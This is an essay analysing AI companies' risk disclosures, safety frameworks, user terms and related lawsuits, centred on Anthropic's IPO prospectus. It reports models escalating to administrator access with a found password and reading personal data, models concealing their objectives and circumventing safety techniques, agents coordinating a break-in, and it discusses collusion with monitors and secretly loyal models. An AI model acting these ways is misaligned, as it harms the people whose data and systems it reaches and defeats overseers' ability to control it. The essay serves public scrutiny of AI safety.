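A large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but if it misleads people who buy its shares, it may owe them billions. Anthropic therefore had good reason to choose its words carefully in October 2026, when it told prospective shareholders what could go wrong with its models. AI companies also write terms of service, which promise users almost nothing.

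### Ninety pages of warnings

A US company must file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public. More than 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe risk factors, meaning things that could make the shares lose value. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that this section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

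The most widely quoted warning, from Anthropic's SEC filing, is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic reports that people are worried without saying whether it agrees with them, and it ties the danger to AI that lacks "appropriate safeguards", so the sentence would be very hard to prove false. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been much blunter elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

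Other warnings are more specific, and some describe things that have already happened. Anthropic admits that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them before. Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also describes the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. In one, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator and then read someone's personal information. Anthropic adds that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks. This is more careful than the claim it made in its letter to Congress and later retreated from, because it leaves open the possibility that the evidence was hard to find.

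Anthropic also warns about its own dependence on Claude. The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Nolan reports that Anthropic also admits the models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

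Anthropic thinks the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This warning gets less attention than the one about extinction, but it may matter more to possible victims. Insurers can pay for house fires because few customers have one in any given year, but they cannot easily pay for a disaster that hits a large part of the economy at once.

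Anthropic could not pay for such a disaster alone either. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, which would cover about a quarter of the damage from a $500 billion incident. The company also has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Victims or governments would have to bear most of the loss.

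Anthropic's IPO filing treats talking about the dangers of AI as a risk factor. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic also tells investors that plaintiffs could use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

### Three warnings beside the safety policy

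Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers several of the same problems, so readers can check whether the company tells investors the same thing it tells the public.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This warning is consistent with Anthropic's safety policy only because, in February, the company dropped its promise to pause in that situation.

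EconoTimes reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its tests show a need for more work, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's policy goes further and requires a delay in certain competitive situations. Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and the voluntary training delay it announced in November supports his view.

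In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, largely because it thought its models probably couldn't evade oversight secretly. Two months later, it told investors in its prospectus that the models were getting better at circumventing safety techniques. Both statements can be true, since a model can improve at hiding its aims and still be bad at it. Readers need both documents because the report describes the current level of risk and the prospectus describes how that risk is changing.

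The prospectus also makes one of Anthropic's plans for automated research look weaker, because the systematic assessments of its models' behaviour may become less reliable even if the company carries out all of them.

**Noticing that research has sped up.** The same threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and Anthropic rewrote its warning about this twice in just over two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions:

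| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one until afterwards, and it might "imminently meet" the policy's definition |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also dropped a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when.

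The policy and the prospectus are consistent on the definition, but the prospectus gives a reason to doubt that the policy will work in time. A threshold has no effect until someone notices that the company has reached it, and Anthropic admits that it has noticed late before. Anthropic can also act on expected progress, but this makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic disclosed the decision in its amended prospectus, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. People who relied on Anthropic's safety publications could therefore have missed one of the most important decisions it has made under its policy. Anthropic also told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The policy already lists what the company plans to do at that point, so it is unclear what remained to evaluate.

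### Why lawyers write prospectuses this way

The cover of the prospectus states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share markets, reviews filings but does not vouch for them. The threat of lawsuits is the main pressure on companies to tell the truth.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact, or leaves out a material fact that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. If someone pays $100 for a share and it is worth $60 when they sue, they can claim up to $40, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can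 also be liable, unless they investigated properly.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. If a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out its shareholders, the expected loss is $100 million. A careful lawyer would be unlikely to omit a risk of that size, so very unlikely catastrophes belong in a prospectus for the same reason as fairly likely lawsuits.

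Specific warnings also protect the company, though less in an initial public offering than afterwards. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary statements, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. The exclusion makes sense because investors know least about a company when it first sells shares. Now that Anthropic is listed, the Act can protect many of its later forecasts.

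For the prospectus itself, Anthropic has to rely on an older rule made by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. A federal appeals court applied it in 1993 to bonds that had financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The bond prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, but it soon failed to do so. The investors still lost their lawsuit because the same document had warned them in detail about that possibility. The court stressed that the warnings were tailored to the casino, and that a vague reminder about investment risk would not have been enough.

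The doctrine protects predictions but not false statements about the past or present. In 2023, another appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when the firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without ruling on the issue.

This probably explains some of Anthropic's more awkward sentences, such as the statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Similarly, the amendment of 2 November says that the company had failed to notice an acceleration, where the earlier text said only that it might. The State of AI, a news site, says of the whole filing that Anthropic used to be able to talk about existential risk with little consequence, but can be liable for its risk factors.

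### Why the list tells a reader little about probability

Companies warn investors about almost everything because an unnecessary warning adds only a little to their legal fees, while leaving out a necessary one may mean compensating thousands of shareholders. A reader can therefore learn very little from the presence of a warning.

An investor may learn almost nothing from a warning in a prospectus, even if it is accurate. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious, and the company's lawyers would include a warning 99% of the time if it were serious and 90% of the time if it were remote. Finding the warning raises the investor's estimate only to about 11%.

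SEC rules discourage generic risk factors and require a summary of no more than two pages when the full list exceeds 15 pages. But they do not require companies to state probabilities, and Anthropic has little reason to volunteer them. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% would not help investors much, because it covers AI from every developer over an unspecified period rather than the danger from Anthropic's products.

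Changes to the list are usually more informative than the list. Lawyers do not rewrite a paragraph a week after filing it unless they have new facts or somebody has objected to the old wording. A reader therefore learns more about Anthropic from the change of "may not identify" to "in the past not identified" than from the much more alarming sentence about humanity.

The list is also selective, because a danger belongs in it only if it could cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. Anthropic's risk reports already partly cover catastrophic risks, so the statement would add most on ordinary harms.

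Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets the directors spend money on safety that a profit-seeking shareholder might prefer to keep. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so someone harmed by a model could not sue the company for breaching this duty.

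### What users agree to

Investors can sue over a false prospectus, but people who use a chatbot start from a much weaker position. In the consumer terms that were current in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied their services "as is", a standard phrase in software contracts that means the customer gets no warranty of quality. They also limited how much a customer could recover:

| | OpenAI, US terms | Anthropic, consumer terms |
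|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty; users must not treat answers as their only source of truth | No warranty; users should check answers independently |
| Most the company would pay | The customer's payments over 12 months, or $100 if that is more | The customer's payments over six months, or $100 if that is more |
| Limit for a $20 monthly subscription | $240 | $120 |
| Limit for a free account | $100 | $100 |

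These limits contrast with the companies' public claims. Anthropic (2026) described its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" at the foot of the web page where it announced the share sale. If one of those products gave a subscriber ruinous advice, the terms would limit the company's liability to a small sum.

Offering a product "as is" does not mean that the company thinks it is dangerous, since makers of word processors use the same phrase. A chatbot answers questions on every subject for hundreds of millions of people, and no company could afford to guarantee each answer. But a company could offer a much narrower warranty. OpenAI, for instance, could promise that its parental controls work as described, since it designs and tests them itself.

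The liability limits are also not always enforceable, and both companies acknowledge that some places do not allow them. British law does not let a business use its terms to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and European rules presume such terms are unfair. In the United States the law varies by state, and courts are reluctant to enforce a limit against someone who has suffered a serious physical injury.

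OpenAI has relied on its terms of use to defend itself in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that Raine had broken the terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and cited the clause in which users accept that they rely on its answers at their own risk. The consent argument is awkward for OpenAI because the company advertises protections for teenagers, and those protections matter most for teenagers who ignore the rules.

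### The attorneys general against OpenAI

A state government has not accepted the terms of service, so the $100 limit does not apply to it. State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, which generally forbid businesses from misleading the public about something that matters to a purchase. They can ask for penalties and for court orders that change how the business operates.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm.

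OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court appears to have ruled on the October allegations by early December.

These harms fall far below the bar for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could lose all of these cases even if it followed the framework perfectly. The states need to show that OpenAI gave people a false impression of how safe ChatGPT was. They don't need to show a catastrophe, or even that ChatGPT is more dangerous than other chatbots.

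The small print would probably not protect OpenAI if they succeed. In 2008, a federal appeals court considered a toddler snack that the food company Gerber sold in packaging showing fruit the snack did not contain. Gerber argued that parents could read the ingredients on the side of the box. The court answered that reasonable shoppers should not have to look there to correct a misleading impression from the front. By the same logic, a parent who has read that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers should not have to find the warranty clause to learn that OpenAI does not promise this.

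### Vague praise and factual claims

OpenAI's best defence may be that some of its statements were too vague to mislead anyone. Courts call vague praise puffery, and companies are generally free to use it. The usual example is the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over it and won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the result in 2000. The slogan alone was only an opinion, because nobody can measure whether a pizza is "better". The court said the slogan became misleading once Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of the two companies' sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that those claims affected what people bought.

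Judges therefore ask whether someone could prove the statement true or false and whether a reasonable person would rely on it. Context counts as well. Three statements about the safety of an AI product might fare quite differently:

- "We put safety at the frontier" is almost certainly puffery, because no test could disprove it.
- "We have industry-leading protections for teenagers" is partly factual. "Industry-leading" may be vague, but either the protections exist or they do not, and a parent might well rely on them.
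- "We alert a parent whenever a teenager discusses suicide" is a factual claim. A single failure might not make it deceptive, but the company would be in trouble if it knew that the alerts often failed.

Safety claims can also mislead investors. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's earlier safety statements, which included its accident rate. A federal judge let the case go ahead. General praise for a company's commitment to safety looks much more like a factual claim when numbers accompany it.

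Calling a statement an opinion does not always protect a company. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Even if the belief is sincere, the statement may mislead investors, who would expect it to have a proper basis. If an AI company says it believes the risk from its models is low, investors would likewise assume that it had run serious tests. If it had not, phrasing the claim as a belief might not protect the company.

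These rules unfortunately discourage companies from publishing specific safety results. A company can say that it cares deeply about safety with hardly any legal risk, but it takes on some risk when it publishes a success rate for its filters. A company that publishes the rate therefore deserves more credit, even if the rate is disappointing.

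## Which risks does no framework cover?

The state lawsuits against OpenAI concern harms that the company never meant its safety framework to cover. People who suffer those harms can at least go to court. For some other AI risks, it is much harder to find anyone with a duty to act.

A company's framework can miss a harm for four main reasons. The harm may be too small to reach the severity threshold. It may build up over time instead of happening in a single incident. It may come from many models instead of one. Or the person behind it may not be someone the company regards as an adversary. These reasons matter to different degrees for seven risks:

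| Risk | Main reason frameworks miss it | What deals with it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm to users | Each case is far below the severity threshold | Another instrument: consumer law and product rules |
| Many small harms that add up | There is no single incident | Another instrument: consumer and fraud law. Meta's framework also covers scams |
| Lawful military and surveillance use | The government is a customer, not an adversary | Another instrument: usage policies, which companies can change |
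| Concentration of power | The company's own leaders are not adversaries | Mentioned without a binding duty |
| Job loss | There is no single incident, and many models contribute | Mentioned without a binding duty |
| Slow loss of human influence | There is no single incident, and many models contribute | Mentioned without a binding duty |
| Failures among interacting AI systems | Companies test one model at a time | Apparently nothing |

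The claim that no framework covers any of the seven risks is therefore too strong. It is also based mainly on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and other companies' frameworks may contain exceptions. But Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks they scored tended to cover only predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

### Harm to users, one conversation at a time

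A chatbot can damage someone's mental health through ordinary conversation. If a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him, a friend will probably disagree or get tired of the subject, but a sycophantic model, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear, may agree with him every night for three months.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people a week. A small change in how a model answers can therefore affect large numbers of vulnerable people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

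Together, such harms could conceivably reach the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI calls severe. They would probably still not meet its requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because the company can retrain a model that answers badly. That is a fair reason to deal with them through product rules and consumer law. One framework, xAI's, does include sycophancy. xAI trains against it and measures it, but as a possible contributor to loss of control rather than as a danger to the user.

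### Small losses that add up

If a mistake in a tax assistant cost each of its 20 million users $50, the total loss would be $1 billion. Yet hardly anyone would notice their share, let alone hire a lawyer.

California's law covers only single incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also mentions harm "arising from a single incident", but introduces the phrase with "including", so the framework could also cover harms that build up gradually. Nothing in it clearly requires OpenAI to cover them.

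The best counterexample is in Meta's framework. One outcome Meta commits to preventing is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from scams. In its scenario, a model might run tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts, win victims' trust and launder the money. If 100,000 people each lost $10,000, the total would be $1 billion, with no single large theft.

Meta identifies what currently limits scammers, such as the staff they need to write to victims, and tests whether a model removes those limits. If it does, Meta can rate the model as high risk, and must then add safeguards before deploying it. So a company can set a threshold for harms that are individually small.

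OpenAI comes close to covering this in its research category on autonomous replication, which includes illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm. But the category is only a subject for study, and it excludes activities that rely on abilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking.

Both examples involve crime. The tax assistant's unintentional error would fall under consumer law, which is better suited to it. A regulator can sue on behalf of all 20 million users, and in some countries the users can bring a class action.

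### When the government is the customer

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch a population of about 16 million. AI can listen to calls, read messages and summarise what it finds, so a government could watch its citizens as closely with a much smaller staff. In a war, AI can also suggest targets faster than officers can check them. None of these uses requires a jailbreak, and some are legal.

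Companies mostly design their safeguards against terrorists, criminals and hostile states. xAI says it may reduce risk by reserving its models' full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. That is a sensible way to guard against terrorists, but it does nothing to stop a government agency with full access from misusing the models.

Anthropic recommends defending models against the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Participants in such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A government could therefore count as a safe partner by this standard and still use AI to watch its own citizens.

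Where AI laws exempt governments, other laws still apply, including privacy law and the law of war. If a use complies with those laws, the remaining limit is the usage policy, in which a company can refuse to sell a service even if it is legal.

Usage policies can change quickly, though. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google still relies on practices that follow those Principles to deal with the risks its safety framework leaves out.

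A reasonable objection is that elected governments should decide how to use AI in war and policing, and that companies should not overrule them. This argument is good where courts and legislators can see what government agencies do, but much weaker where they can't or where the customer is an unelected government.

### Controls on the chief executive

People trying to seize power illegally have usually needed thousands of helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. A person who controlled enough capable AI might need far fewer.

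The head of an AI company could use an unfiltered internal model to break into rivals' systems or look for material to blackmail officials. They could also have a model secretly trained to be loyal to them, and if an army then bought that model, the hidden loyalty would come with it. There is no well-known case of either, but the abilities that make a model useful to a company would also make it useful to a leader with bad intentions.

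Anthropic recommends that controls on insiders bind even the chief executive once AI can automate research, which is the clearest counterexample to the claim that frameworks ignore this danger. Developers would probably need an internal usage policy, with monitoring or restrictions that even the most privileged staff could not bypass. They would also have to consider that internal tools have fewer restrictions than public products and that an insider might modify a model.

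Anthropic lists preventing misuse by insiders among the measures it cannot commit to alone. This is odd because the argument about careless competitors hardly applies when a company does not need its rivals' cooperation to stop its own chief executive from misusing a model.

Anthropic plans to have AI check its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. The same checks should look for training data that conflicts with its public Constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They might well reveal an attempt to train a secret loyalty into a model, but the policy does not specify who controls the checks or whether the chief executive could switch them off.

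Much also depends on whom employees can report concerns to. At Anthropic, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. No such rule covers reports about the chief executive, although the board gets quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Meta is developing a process in which reports go to its internal governance team and to two people who also decide whether to release models, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

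OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal models only when the risk comes from getting around oversight. It may not cover a model that obeys a bad order from the chief executive, since obeying such an order does not necessarily get around oversight.

Ordinary law forbids hacking, blackmail and coups, and competition law limits some kinds of economic power. But a law against seizing power does little good once someone has seized it, so the controls have to work before that happens.

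### Jobs

When AI can do a task more cheaply, employers may hire fewer people to do it. This can happen without large layoffs, because a firm can choose not to replace people who leave. Cheaper work can also create new jobs, but not necessarily for the same people or soon enough to help them.

Some companies already measure how well AI can replace workers. Anthropic judges whether its models could replace its own researchers. OpenAI sets its High level for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Meta checks whether a model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more.

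These companies worry about AI progress getting out of control, not about what happens to the engineers. Their tests cannot predict how many jobs will disappear, since a firm may do more engineering if it becomes cheaper. But the tests do measure something relevant to job losses, which weakens the excuse that nobody can.

Job losses could cause enough economic damage to meet the threshold in OpenAI's framework. If two million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $240 billion in wages over two years. OpenAI does not specify whether lost wages count as damage, and some of the money would go to customers and shareholders. Even if lost wages did count, job losses would probably fail the test for immediate or irremediable harm, because governments can retrain and support people. They would also be hard to attribute to one model, since a bank might cut its staff after buying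 tools from three developers.

Bengio and colleagues treat labour market effects as a systemic risk and give them their own section, but their report does not recommend specific policies and binds no company. Anthropic's researchers who study AI's effects on society can warn people about job losses, but the company has not said that they can delay a release.

Unemployment insurance and redundancy rules reduce the harm of job loss, and they place duties on governments and employers rather than AI developers. That is probably the right division, since a developer cannot run a welfare system. But developers know which tasks their customers are automating, and governments would be better prepared if they knew too.

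### Losing influence without a takeover

Job losses could also reduce people's influence. Governments and employers listen to people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. Strikes are powerful because they stop that work. If AI could do it instead, strikes would lose most of their force, even if people kept all their current legal rights. Researchers call this kind of slow loss of influence "gradual disempowerment".

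Each step in losing control to AI can look harmless. A benefits office might start by having an official check ten AI decisions an hour. To save money, it raises the number to 100, which leaves 36 seconds for each. A few years later, it stops checking the simple cases. Eventually nobody in the office knows how to decide a claim without AI. The officials have lost control gradually, without the model malfunctioning or deceiving anyone.

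Anthropic offers some early evidence of this pattern. When it searched for incidents like its cybersecurity break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. One person working full time and spending five minutes on each would have needed nearly 400 years. Using AI was the only practical choice, but it meant that people relied on AI to tell them what AI had done. Anthropic expects that AI may come to do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and it recommends that developers then consider carefully whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

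Meta describes the danger most directly, warning that "effective human intervention may inadvertently become infeasible" as society relies more on AI. It expects to need new tests and monitoring, including analysis of how its staff use internal models. But Meta lists this risk among its emerging outcomes, which have no thresholds.

Google comes closer to a binding duty. It sets thresholds for automated AI research because such research could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". But these thresholds depend on what one model can do, so a benefits office could give up control to a cheap, mediocre model without crossing them.

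### When safe systems meet

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same textbook about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to stay slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because its seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the competitor if an order came in.

Each rule made sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. A book that started at $100 would cost over $23 million after 52 rounds, and the real price peaked at about that level. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

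Nobody bought the book, so it did no damage. But on 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 1,000 points, most of which it soon recovered. AI agents that trade, buy electricity or defend computer networks could react to one another in similar ways, and they are much harder to predict than a pricing formula.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example with advanced AI. The agents spread their plan through a shared message board. An agent working alone would have had no messages to read, so a test of a single agent would have missed this behavior. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it could later reconstruct the whole incident. If they had belonged to five different companies, no company would have had all the records.

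Companies mostly assess one model at a time. xAI states that its evaluation and mitigation strategy "focuses on individual model behaviors". OpenAI and Meta are partial exceptions. OpenAI studies whether a model might collude with another that is supposed to oversee it, and Meta may explore how risks arise when a task is split among several models. Neither company commits to testing how its agents behave alongside a competitor's.

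Testing combinations of models would be difficult. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the results might change whenever a company updated one of the models. European law requires companies to look for further systemic risks, so a company could choose to study the risks from combinations, but no current rule appears to require it.

Stock markets have a more practical solution. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced rules that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast. They did not have to predict how every pair of trading programs would interact, because the exchange can stop all of them at once. There is no equivalent of an exchange that can pause AI agents interacting on the open internet.

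### Why a framework should be narrow

Companies should not necessarily add all seven risks to their frameworks. A capability threshold is useful because the company has to act when a model reaches it. If a company set a threshold for job loss, almost every useful model might cross it. The company would then have to stop selling its products or get used to ignoring its thresholds, including the one for biological weapons.

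More duties can also make the existing work worse. Anthropic used to require comprehensive tests after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In 2024, it extended the interval to six months because the old schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A team that also had to assess unemployment and loneliness would probably have the same problem.

Independent scientists have made a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in their 2025 report but dropped them in 2026 to focus on risks from AI's most advanced abilities. They argue that careful analysis of these risks is especially valuable because the uncertainty is so high.

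These are strong arguments for a short list, but a short list is safe only if someone keeps looking for missing risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The 2026 frameworks from Google, Meta and xAI do provide for finding new risks, and Meta holds workshops with experts to look for them. But Meta will add a new risk only if it meets the same four criteria, so a slow harm discovered in a workshop might be left out of the framework.

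### Naming an owner for the rest

A company that leaves a risk out of its framework should name whoever is responsible for that risk. Bengio and colleagues do something like this when they narrow their scope and refer readers to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI for the broader questions.

Companies vary in how clearly they say what handles the risks their frameworks exclude. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it listed the policies and investigations that would address persuasion instead. Anthropic names its Usage Policy and its research on society. Meta refers only to "other safety and integrity processes" without naming them, so a reader cannot look them up.

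Even a named policy is not quite an owner, because somebody has to notice the harm and be able to do something about it. A better exclusion might read:

> This framework does not cover psychological harm to users. Our head of user safety is responsible for this risk, publishes figures on it every three months, and can delay a release.

This would add two sentences to a framework and no new thresholds. OpenAI could include something similar in its rewritten framework.

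An internal owner could work well for harm to users and for small losses that add up, but not for misuse by the company's leaders, who could dismiss the owner. A board or regulator that the leaders do not control should own that risk. Lawful military use similarly needs oversight by a legislature or court that can see what the government is doing.

No single company can take responsibility for unemployment, the decline of human influence or the behaviour of its rivals' agents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a US federal framework, accepts that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". But the first aim it lists is to address frontier risks to national security and public safety. A law with only that aim could leave out the same slow harms that the companies' own frameworks leave out.

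Companies could still give governments the information they need to address these risks. They could publish figures on which kinds of work their customers automate and how often people overrule a model's decisions, and report incidents involving another company's agents. Each company has only part of this information, so a public body would have to combine it.

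## Are the disclaimers honest calibration or evasion?

A company that leaves a risk to someone else may be admitting that it cannot control the risk, or it may be avoiding work it could do. A disclaimer is calibrated if the company promises about as much as it has good reason to think it can deliver, and evasive if the company could promise more but would rather not. The same sentence can be either, so readers need evidence from outside the text to tell which it is.

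Most of the argument concerns Anthropic, which made a particularly firm promise and withdrew it in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy.

### The case for calibration

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that a safety goal does the most good when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running a 5K, which he finishes faster when he is trying for a personal record than when he is trying for a world record.

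Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks. The company had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partners that host its models to run the same filters. That took many teams with other priorities, and he thinks they would not have managed it without something like the published policy.

Anthropic's leaders thought their models might need the next set of safeguards, against government-backed thieves, within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in that time without halting or nearly halting development. Staff could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far off.

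Karnofsky also worried about the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted people to be able to assess risk without that pressure.

This is a good argument, since an inspector who must close the factory after finding a fault has a reason to find fewer faults. But that reason exists partly because the inspector works for the factory. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders make the decision about thresholds.

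The immaturity of testing also supports Karnofsky's side. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biology, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A company that cannot tell when it has crossed a line cannot honestly promise to stop exactly there, but it can still promise to act once it cannot rule out having crossed it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

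GovAI thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and really stop, keep it and use the policy's escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. GovAI's researchers at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise but came to prefer it to the other options, partly because the escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk.

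They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. Neither promise depends on competitors or on better tests, so the case for calibration doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

### People relied on the promise

Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's honesty in saying it no longer intends to keep its old commitments, but argues that the company must still answer for making them. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions,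 not that Anthropic would never change them.

If outsiders believed the promise, it probably changed what they did. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to strict ones.

In exchanges that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had helped with recruitment and that many statements from 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they should have. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. But he disputed the point about regulation, arguing that the original aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

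Thomas also revealed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the next month. The board approved it only shortly before publication, so Anthropic had not secretly decided to drop the promise a year earlier. But outsiders relied for about thirteen months on a commitment that people inside the company were openly discussing replacing. This is the best evidence of evasion in the episode, and Anthropic could have avoided the problem with a short public note that the commitment was under review.

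Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks people should still hold the company to account. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Karnofsky is mostly defending the new policy, while the critics are mostly attacking what Anthropic said about the old one.

### Limits that loosen when they begin to bind

A broader charge is that companies keep their limits only until the limits would constrain them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework after its models had reached the second of four risk levels. Two weeks after announcing that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

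Anthropic had also broadened the exception to its promise before it needed to use it. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was recklessly heading for catastrophe. GovAI points out that the second version allowed this if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

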